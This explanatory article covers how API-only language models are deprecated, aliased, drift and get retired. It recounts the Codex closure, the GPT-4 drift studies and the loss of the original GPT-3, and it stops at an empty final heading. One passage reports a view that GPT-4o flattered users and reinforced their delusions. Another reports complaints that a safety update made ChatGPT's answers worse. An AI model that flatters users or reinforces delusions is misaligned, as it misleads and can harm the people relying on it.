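# When API-only language models are retired: sampling them while they run or keeping weights to run later

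## What does it mean that a model exists only behind an API?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Some developers publish their weights. Many others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. People outside the company can use such a model for years without having a copy of it. When the company shuts the model down, they have only the outputs they already saved.

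La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, contrasted models available only through an API with models that users run themselves, and pointed out that nobody outside the developer can evaluate a withdrawn model or compare it with its successor. The two kinds are usually called closed and open-weight models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. For a model to count as open-weight under their definition, the developer must release the weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input.

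Historians want a record of how systems that millions of people used answered, and linguists want machine-written text to compare with human writing and with text from later models. Scientists need the same model to repeat a published experiment. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that no official interface allows this after a shutdown. Users who have come to rely on a retired model have to move to another.

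### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer sends a model the words "The best thing about AI is its ability to", an example from the Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* The text a user sends is called the prompt. The request also includes the model's name and some settings.

The server first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which becomes six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI's *Key concepts* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Customers pay per token, often at different rates for input (the tokens they send) and output (the tokens they receive). OpenAI's *Models* page lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and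 $50 per million output tokens.

The server then runs the tokens through the weights to compute a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example has only three possible continuations, with invented probabilities shown in the temperature 1 column.

| Next token | Log-probability | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
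|---|---|---|---|---|
| " learn" | −0.69 | 100% | 65.8% | 50% |
| " predict" | −1.20 | 0% | 23.7% | 30% |
| " help" | −1.61 | 0% | 10.5% | 20% |

Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At temperature 1, the software draws a token according to the model's own probabilities. At any other temperature T above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, which favours the tokens that were already likely. The formula is undefined at zero, and by convention temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token.

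The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit. Then the server sends the text back.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. Users can add them up to get the log-probability of a whole passage. But users still see only a small part of what the server computed. OpenAI, for example, returns the log-probability of each token in the reply and of a limited number of the most likely alternatives at each position. Some recent models expose less. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, according to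 its *Model deprecations* page.

A saved reply is therefore one draw from a distribution that the user never sees in full. If the programmer sends the same prompt again, the answer may well differ. OpenAI lets customers of some models fix a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. It promises only "(mostly) deterministic" results, though, because it sometimes changes its system configuration.

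The output also depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests, usually in the role of an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares the two kinds on the same prompt, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model, continued with similar requests, the first of which was to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, gave an answer that began "People went to the moon".

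The difference matters in practice to anyone collecting outputs. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built two collections of machine-written English and Czech by giving models the first 500 words of human texts and having them continue, once at temperature 0 and once at temperature 1. The 500 words were enough for base models, but instruction-tuned models also needed an explicit instruction to continue the text in the same style. Without one, they tended to analyse or summarise the text, or to answer questions in it.

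### Weights, service and outputs

People who say that a model has disappeared may mean its weights, the service that ran them, or its recorded outputs, any of which can outlast the others.

The service is everything between the user and the weights. Michaelov and colleagues list many parts that a provider may add, including a system prompt (instructions that the provider puts before the user's text), filters on what the model may return, web search and hidden reasoning steps. The service also includes the rule for choosing tokens, the software versions and the hardware. Providers rarely disclose these details. Michaelov and colleagues cite the original GPT-3 as a language model that its provider hosted without a larger system around it.

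A change to the service around a model can alter its answers even when the model stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its systems encoded images for them. The model names stayed the same, but results on visual tasks improved, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the two models on images before the fix has results from a version of the service that is no longer available.

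Weights can also be kept after a service ends. Anthropic stops answering requests to a retired Claude model, such as Claude 3 Haiku, which it retired on April 20, 2026. But it has committed to keeping the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Retirement dates can also differ by platform, because Amazon Bedrock and Google's equivalent, two cloud platforms that offer Claude models, set their own.

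A provider can also stop serving an open-weight model, but the consequences are much milder. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own earlier study, which had named fifteen models on hosted endpoints (the network addresses at which providers serve models). They took their measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026. When they queried the endpoints again on August 17, ten of the models were gone, including gemma3:12b, which had come second in one of their rankings. Neither they nor a reviewer could still query it there, but the study's raw outputs survive, and so do the weights, which Google publishes for download. A reader with suitable hardware could run the model themselves, although their software and settings might not match those of the lost endpoint.

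Michaelov and colleagues caution that a developer can update or withdraw an open-weight model as well. They advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded the model and to store a copy if they have the means.

For many closed models, the public has only the outputs. OpenAI shut down GPT-4.5 preview on July 14, 2025, less than five months after its release and without having published the weights. Milička and colleagues had already sampled it, and their texts are still free to download. Outputs can also be lost while a model is still running. If nobody saved the replies behind a published result, sending the same prompts again may not reproduce them, because replies vary from one request to the next.

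### Snapshots, aliases and shutdown dates

To know which model produced a saved output, one has to know what the model's name referred to at the time. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page says snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its performance and behaviour stay consistent. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot. In 2026 the alias gpt-4 pointed to gpt-4-0613, the snapshot of June 13, 2023.

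The provider can later point an alias at a different model. OpenAI introduced the name chat-latest on May 28, 2026 for the model then in use in ChatGPT, and changed the model behind it on June 24, August 6 and October 7. (OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot, though it behaves like an alias.) A paper that reports only "chat-latest, summer 2026" could be describing any of three models. OpenAI warns that behaviour can change between snapshots and recommends that customers name a particular one. Naming a particular snapshot removes the ambiguity about the model, but the rest of the service can still change, as the image bug shows.

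OpenAI's *Deprecations* page defines deprecation as "the process of retiring a model or endpoint". A model becomes deprecated on the day OpenAI announces its shutdown date, and it keeps working until that date. "Shut down" and "sunset" both mean that the model is no longer accessible. A "legacy" model no longer receives updates, and OpenAI expects to deprecate it eventually. Anthropic uses "legacy" and "deprecated" in much the same way and says "retired" where OpenAI says "shut down".

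OpenAI deprecated gpt-4-0613 on April 22, 2026 and set its shutdown for October 23, so the deprecated model still answered requests for six months. Notice periods differ between companies and between kinds of model. Official dates can also be unclear. OpenAI's list gives gpt-4-1106-preview two shutdown dates, March 26 and October 23, 2026.

None of these terms means that the weights are deleted. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for their use, to keep running a model after its shutdown date, so shutting a model down does not always mean erasing it. But this is an arrangement between OpenAI and particular customers, and it does not give the public the weights or any assurance that the company will keep them.

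### Two meanings of "archiving" and of "re-sampling"

"Archiving a model" can mean storing its outputs or storing its weights, since either can survive without the other. A sample archive holds a collection of outputs, together with the prompts and settings that produced them. Milička and colleagues made one and kept the API's complete responses, including log-probabilities where the provider returned them. A weight archive holds the weights and whatever is needed to run them. Anyone can read a sample archive without special equipment, but it contains replies only to the prompts that somebody sent. With a weight archive, a researcher who has working software and enough computing power can put new questions to the model decades later.

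"Re-sampling" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean querying a model again while the provider still serves it, perhaps to see how much its answers vary or whether they have changed since last year. This tests the service as it is on that day. Re-sampling can also mean regeneration, which is producing new outputs from preserved weights after the original service has ended. For that, somebody has to rebuild the service around the weights.

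Milička and colleagues do not routinely sample open-weight models, because they can store the weights and generate texts later, when the energy may cost less. They give priority to closed models, despite the higher cost, because they can sample these only while the provider still serves them. They started too late to sample the original GPT-3, which they consider "probably lost forever".

Their policy assumes that the weights of a closed model are out of reach, which is true for outsiders. Researchers can decide whether to pay for a sample archive before the shutdown date. But only the provider, or someone it gives the weights to, can make a weight archive, so a researcher who waits to regenerate samples later depends on the provider to keep the weights and eventually let others use them.

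## Why do providers change and withdraw their models?

Providers seem to withdraw working models mainly because newer ones need the same computers. Anthropic gives this reason, while OpenAI has more often mentioned falling use or simplifying its range of models. Providers change models that stay in service for more varied reasons, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies.

### Why a little-used model still costs money

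To answer requests promptly, a server has to hold the model's weights in the memory of its processors, usually GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once). According to La Malfa and colleagues, a model with 7 billion weights needs a GPU with 28 gigabytes of memory at full precision (four bytes per weight). Many operators save space by using two bytes per weight. Even then, GPT-3's 175 billion weights would fill 350 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least five data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

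Those five GPUs stay occupied whether the model receives ten thousand requests an hour or ten. A second model has different weights, so it needs its own memory. The company could unload an idle model, but the next customer would have to wait while the server copied hundreds of gigabytes back into memory.

Low traffic also makes each answer more expensive. To generate each token, the processors have to read a large part of the model's weights from memory, and in many models all of them. If a hundred people are using the model at once, the processors can batch their requests and use each reading for the whole batch, which splits the cost among the users. With only one user, most of the machine's capacity for calculation is wasted.

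Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of public access "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". In other words, keeping twenty models available costs about twice as much as keeping ten, even if customers send no more requests in total. As a rough formula, if it costs *a* to keep one model ready and *b* to answer one request, then *N* models and *R* requests cost *aN* + *bR*. When the company retires a model and its users move to another, *R* stays the same and the company saves *a*. The formula simplifies real costs, since a busy model needs many copies and some models cost more per request than others. Anthropic has not published the figures behind its statement.

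Providers are limited by hardware as well as money. Anthropic says on its deprecations page that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity to some customers after a shutdown is consistent with this, because those customers pay to keep the machines reserved.

"Complexity" covers work that more hardware would not remove. For ChatGPT, eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring, which OpenAI must provide for each additional model.

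### Falling use, simpler menus and safety

OpenAI cited "declining usage" in September 2025, when it announced that it would retire a group of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots. In April 2026 it emailed developers about another group, giving better reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons, according to a copy of the email on its developer forum, *Deprecation notice*. OpenAI also says generally that it retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones.

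OpenAI said in January 2026, as quoted by eWeek, that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, which is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but later restored it. When OpenAI announced the second removal, for February 13, 2026, it explained that some paying customers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions around model releases, found that users judged releases partly by continuity, access and emotional attachment. It recommends that providers keep established models available during transitions where possible.

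Some people saw this attachment as a reason to withdraw the model. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, one supporter of the retirement argued that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for the API shutdowns, but it does reserve the right to retire a model faster if safety or compliance requires it.

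### The Codex closure of March 2023

On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI told Codex users that it would shut the models down that Thursday. OpenAI had offered Codex, a family of models based on GPT-3 and trained to write code, as a free, limited beta since 2021. Researchers also used its best-known member, code-davinci-002, for tasks that had little to do with programming. jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on prompting methods for school mathematics problems, complained on Twitter that all the papers in that field from the previous year or so had relied on code-davinci-002.

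*OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found 96 computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv that were written since August 2021 and had "Codex" in the abstract. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this was probably an undercount because it left out drafts and papers published elsewhere. But a paper can mention Codex in its abstract without having run it, so 96 is only a rough measure of how many results depended on the model.

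OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement for Codex. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that it was worse than Codex in some settings. More importantly, a researcher cannot check an old result with a different model, because if the result fails to appear, the cause could be either the new model or a flaw in the original paper. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that language models had become privately controlled research infrastructure. Many academics relied on the same models for their work, but a company could withdraw them within a week. They suggested open models such as BLOOM as a way around the problem.

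OpenAI's spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick replied that Codex had been a free beta with strict usage limits from the start and was not one of the company's "actual widely available models". This fairly described what OpenAI had promised, but it did not help anyone with an unfinished experiment. After further criticism, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had underestimated the model's popularity and would keep supporting it for researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reports both replies.

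Researchers had to apply for continued access to code-davinci-002, and OpenAI decided whom to admit and promised access only for "a limited period of time". OpenAI's list of shutdowns includes the model a second time, with the date January 4, 2024. If researchers also lost access then, they had a little over nine extra months.

### How much notice do users get now?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish minimum notice periods.

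| Provider | Kind of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preview models | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released models | 60 days |

Anthropic's five retirement announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days' notice, close to its minimum. Earlier, it gave users of Claude 3 Opus just over six months. For newer models, Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire them. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is November 9, 2027.

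OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, which it will shut down on December 11, 2026, but only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. According to its current list, it announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down the latter two on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that three months is half the promised period and that OpenAI gave no reason. On October 30, a user of OpenAI's developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". The January date had not changed by December 4, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

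Minimum periods are a poor guide to how long a model will last. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2023 that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only three months, but gpt-4-0314, the GPT-4 snapshot of March 2023, worked until March 26, 2026. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the date in its full model name.

OpenAI and Anthropic set the following dates for their main text models in 2026 and early 2027. Those from December 11 onward still lay ahead in early December. (OpenAI's names that begin with "o" belong to earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.)

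| Shutdown date | Provider | Models |
|---|---|---|
| January 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus |
| February 17 | OpenAI | chatgpt-4o-latest |
| February 19 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| March 26 | OpenAI | gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-0125-preview |
| April 20 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku |
| June 15 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 23 | OpenAI | Chat and coding variants of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 |
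| August 5 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 28 | OpenAI | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, babbage-002, davinci-002 |
| October 23 | OpenAI | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, GPT-4.1 nano, o1, o1-pro, o3-mini, o4-mini |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 11 | OpenAI | GPT-5 (with its mini, nano and pro versions), o3, o3-pro |
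| January 14, 2027 | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini |
| January 22, 2027 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 1, 2027 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 nano |

The October 23 shutdown was the largest of these for anyone who works with older research. It included the snapshots behind the plain names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had carried it out.

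OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API four days later. The first dated snapshot, from May 2024, followed on October 23, and the two later snapshots are due to be removed in January 2027. A statement that GPT-4o "was retired in 2026" could therefore refer to any of the first three dates, and it would be wrong about the November 2024 snapshot.

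A shutdown also removes models that the list does not name. Some customers have fine-tuned OpenAI's models, meaning they trained them further on their own examples. These fine-tuned models run on OpenAI's servers and stop working on the same day as the model they came from. Customers who lose a fine-tuned GPT-4o on January 14 will not be able to train a replacement through OpenAI's self-service platform, because it stops accepting new training jobs from its last eligible customers on January 6.

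Some users look for a record of a model only after it is retired. On October 14, 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, which OpenAI had shut down more than two years earlier. The request still had no replies more than a month later.

### Withdrawal by government order

A company's notice period applies only to changes and withdrawals the company chooses to make. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

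Anthropic's deprecation history has no entry for this withdrawal because it records scheduled retirements, and Anthropic had not retired these models. Anyone who later uses the list to check when a model was available would therefore miss a 19-day gap. The withdrawal also shows a weakness in waiting for a retirement announcement before collecting outputs. These models returned, but researchers could not have counted on that when the order took effect.

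### How a model changes while its name stays the same

Drift is a change in the behaviour of a model or service whose name stays the same. The simplest cause is the provider pointing an alias at a different model, as OpenAI did with chat-latest three times in 2026.

The provider can also train the model further. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) explains that a chatbot acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning then shapes how the chatbot responds, and can bring out or suppress an ability. Companies fine-tune regularly because it is much cheaper than pre-training. Each round changes the weights, and the provider decides whether to give them a new name.

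Other changes leave the weights alone. A provider can add a sentence to the system prompt, which changes the instructions the model receives with every request. A new filter can replace some replies with refusals. Providers also adjust how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI says in its *Model release notes* for ChatGPT that it tunes this separately for each model and will keep adjusting it. The image bug that OpenAI fixed in September 2026 was also a change outside the weights.

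Chat products probably change more often than API snapshots. When users complained in 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, Kilpatrick replied that models in the API were static and that OpenAI would tell customers about any change. Willison noted in *The API does not just change without us telling you* that this assurance did not mention ChatGPT, which he suspected OpenAI updated much more often. OpenAI announced the image fix, which is consistent with Kilpatrick's statement, but customers who had run their tests before the announcement could not have known that the bug was affecting their results.

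### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of such changes comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1, so that randomness would have little effect. The paper went through more than one version, and the later one covers eight tasks. These are some of its results for GPT-4:

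| Task and measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey questions, answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems, solved by the reply as it stood | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
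| US medical licensing questions, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5's scores often moved in the opposite direction. For instance, they rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime numbers and fell by almost nine points on the Wikipedia questions.

Several of the largest changes were in how the models formatted their answers. In June both models put a line of three quotation-like marks before and after their code, although the prompt had asked for code only, and the website that checked the answers could not run them. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version of GPT-4 solved 70% of the problems, up from 52% for the March version. The Wikipedia result had a similar cause, but there the March version of GPT-4 had the formatting problem. It could find a correct answer but write it in a form that the surrounding program could not read.

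Small changes in an average could also hide larger ones underneath. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers were different. To separate drift from chance, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the opinion questions twice with each snapshot. The March snapshot disagreed with itself on 2.8% of them and the June snapshot on 7.0%, while the two snapshots disagreed with each other on 27%. (Later researchers have developed more formal statistical tests for this kind of comparison.)

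These differences are large but may not be typical. Chen and colleagues chose tasks to show that substantial drift could occur, and did not claim to measure ChatGPT as a whole. They cite an earlier project, ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were less than 5%.

### Did GPT-4 forget how to recognise primes?

The first version of the paper reported a more dramatic result. GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%. News outlets reported these figures, sometimes inaccurately. Fortune (2023) implied that the researchers had repeatedly asked about the number 17077, when they had used 500 different numbers.

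All 500 numbers were prime, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw that this made the test misleading. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called numbers composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed and that the paper had no evidence that it had lost an ability. In their view, all four snapshots were equally bad at the task. The March version of GPT-4 listed a number's possible factors but did not test them.

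Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in the later version, which balanced the set, so a program that always gives the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4's June snapshot scored 51.1% and called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which confirms the critics' account of that snapshot. But the March snapshot scored 84.0%, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer.

The two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. GPT-4 in March could recognise many of the composites with small factors and still fail on almost all the others. If it again identified about 97.6% of the primes, its overall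 score of 84.0% means it identified about 70% of the composites.

The results on the other number puzzle in the paper's later version are harder to explain by guessing, because the answer was a count instead of a yes or no. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers there were in short ranges. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June.

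Those scores came from prompts that told the model to work step by step. Without that instruction, the two snapshots did about equally poorly, scoring 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The instruction helped a lot in March but hardly at all in June, because the June snapshot mostly did not follow it. Its average answer was 10 characters long, down from about 2,160 in March.

The evidence therefore points to a change in how GPT-4 responded to an instruction. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the June snapshot could still do the calculations with a better prompt. A program built around the March behaviour would fail whether the model had lost the ability or only responded differently, so the distinction may matter little to users, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged.

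Nobody outside OpenAI can now run the missing experiment through the ordinary API, because OpenAI shut down both GPT-3.5 snapshots in September 2024, the March snapshot of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June one on October 23. But Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all the replies, so Narayanan and Kapoor could read the March model's reasoning and see that it skipped the divisions. The replies include some from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model whose outputs the forum user was looking for in October 2026.

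### What can users tell from the outside?

Ordinary users have much less evidence of changes than Chen and colleagues did, because they rarely put the same question to two versions. Ma and colleagues studied users' uncertainty about updates to proprietary language models in *Schrödinger's Update* (2024). *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) examined a related problem with face-recognition software that people used to identify historical photographs. In an online experiment and a diary study, users had trouble noticing when the model had changed, and they developed conflicting theories about what was happening. Conversation is a different task from face recognition, and its varied wording could make changes even harder to notice.

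Complaints about chatbots are weak evidence of what a provider has done. Futurism's *Users Are Saying ChatGPT Has Been Lobotomized by a Secret New Update* collected Reddit posts from people who thought a safety update had made ChatGPT worse. They may have been right, but no one had measured the change. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that sceptics in 2023 favoured another explanation, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it.

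Even a careful tester can have trouble telling why a model's answers changed. tairc, in *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, imagines a public agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider might have updated the model, moved an alias, revised a safety policy or changed which tools the model could use. Chance or a fault in the test might also explain the difference. Saved outputs from Friday would show the agency that the answers had changed. To find out why, it would also need to know exactly which version and settings had produced them, and for a closed model the provider holds much of that information.

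## What was lost when the original GPT-3 was switched off?

OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 on January 4, 2024, so its customers can no longer send the model prompts. Many of the model's outputs survive, and its weights may too, but the companies that could have copies of the weights have not released them.

### Why the 2020 model matters

Before GPT-3, developers usually taught a language model a new task by training it further on thousands of examples. OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020), the online repository for the paper that introduced the model, describes how users could instead put an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Prompting with a few examples is called few-shot prompting. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic this way, although it still struggled with some tests. It also wrote news articles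 that human evaluators had difficulty telling from articles by people. It was ten times the size of any earlier model that used all its weights for every token.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Milička and colleagues describe it as the first widely accessible large language model to attract mainstream interest, which makes it an obvious starting point for tracing how machine-written text has changed.

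### Which model was "the original GPT-3"?

OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The largest, davinci, was the base model with 175 billion weights, and people usually mean this one when they speak of the original GPT-3. Several later models have very similar names. OpenAI gives these shutdown dates:

| Name | Model | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3, the base model of 2020 | January 4, 2024 |
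| Fine-tuned davinci | Customers' own versions of it | January 4, 2024 |
| text-davinci-001 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | January 4, 2024 |
| text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 | January 4, 2024 |
| davinci-002 | Replacement base model of 2023 | September 28, 2026 |
| Fine-tuned davinci-002 | Customers' own versions of it | October 23, 2026 |

The numbers in the model names do not form a single series, since davinci-002 is newer than text-davinci-003. Milička and colleagues call the original model "davinci-001", a name that is not on OpenAI's list. A reader who searches for it will probably find text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. But Milička and colleagues clearly mean the base model, because they describe it as the original GPT-3 of 2020 and compare davinci-002 with it.

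They also date the end of davinci-002 to early 2025, about a year and a half before the date on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's date is more credible because the company announced the retirement only on September 26, 2025, and gave customers a year to move. It had stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for davinci-002 in October 2024, but this did not affect ordinary requests.

The name davinci also became unreliable. When OpenAI announced the shutdown in July 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, it said it would automatically switch programs that requested davinci to davinci-002 on January 4, 2024. A program that nobody had updated could therefore have kept receiving answers, but from a different model. Saved outputs labelled "davinci" could have come from either model, depending on when they were made.

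Some people lost access before the official date because OpenAI had already removed the old models from the Playground, a web page where users could try them without writing a program. One user, who had never used the API, complained in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Old models are already gone :(, it said January 4th!*. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had removed them early in case some users had missed the emails about the API.

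### What ended with the service

The most general loss is GPT-3's answer to any prompt that nobody had tried. A historian who wonders how it would have continued a particular speech, or whether it could explain a certain joke, can find out only if somebody tried that prompt at the time and saved the output.

The shutdown also ended measurements that relied on the API returning log-probabilities for text the user supplied. A linguist could send two versions of a sentence and see which one the model gave the higher probability. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) scored some multiple-choice tests by attaching each possible answer to the question in turn and comparing the probabilities. Nobody can now get these numbers from GPT-3 for a new sentence. When OpenAI announced the shutdown, the chat interface it recommended did not yet return log-probabilities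 even for the model's own replies, though OpenAI was working on adding them.

Customers' fine-tuned versions became unavailable on the same day, and their outputs may never have left the customers' businesses. OpenAI has not published a list of these models or said how many there were. They are probably the least documented part of the loss, because outside researchers could test davinci but not customers' fine-tuned versions of it.

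OpenAI acknowledged that moving away from such models was "challenging" and promised support. Customers had to train replacements on davinci-002 or a newer model. Those who chose davinci-002 lost their models a second time on October 23, 2026, less than three years later. (These fine-tuned models lasted 25 days longer than davinci-002 itself, an exception to the usual practice of ending both together.)

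Finally, users lost a powerful base model that had no assistant persona. If a prompt began as a letter, a poem or an angry forum post, davinci tended to continue in that form without being told to. By July 2023, the chat interface accounted for 97% of GPT use in OpenAI's API, and OpenAI had no plans to release new models through the older interface that davinci used. Some base models are still available. Milička and colleagues sampled the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model whose weights Meta has published.

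### Two studies that depended on GPT-3

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to imitate participants in opinion surveys. They gave it short first-person descriptions based on real respondents' backgrounds and called the simulated participants a "silicon sample". In three studies of US politics, they compared GPT-3's answers with those of people from the same groups and found evidence that the model reproduced how people's answers vary with their backgrounds, a property they named algorithmic fidelity. They argued that researchers could use such samples to explore ideas before paying for a survey of real people.

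Other researchers have used the method with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares quick and slow ways of producing silicon samples with GPT 5.4. The quick way did at least as well, but both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones. These results are useful evidence about GPT 5.4, but they cannot settle whether Argyle and colleagues were right about GPT-3, because the later study used a different model and a different national population. A critic who suspects that the 2022 results depended on the wording of the descriptions can no longer test this by rewording them and running GPT-3 again.

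Testing the newest language model is reasonable for many questions in social science, but some studies need an old model because it is old. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes such a study by Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-3 to predict how American liberals and conservatives would differ over COVID-19 policies. The model reproduced the real partisan differences in 84% of cases.

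The result is striking because GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic. That text contained nothing about the later disputes, so any correct prediction had to come from earlier patterns in political language. A newer model might repeat what was in its training text. Even davinci-002 has this problem, because its training data ends in September 2021 according to OpenAI, or June 2021 according to Milička and colleagues, and both dates are more than a year into the pandemic. Somebody could train a new model on older text and try to repeat the finding, but that would not test the model that Kozlowski and colleagues used.

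### Which outputs survive?

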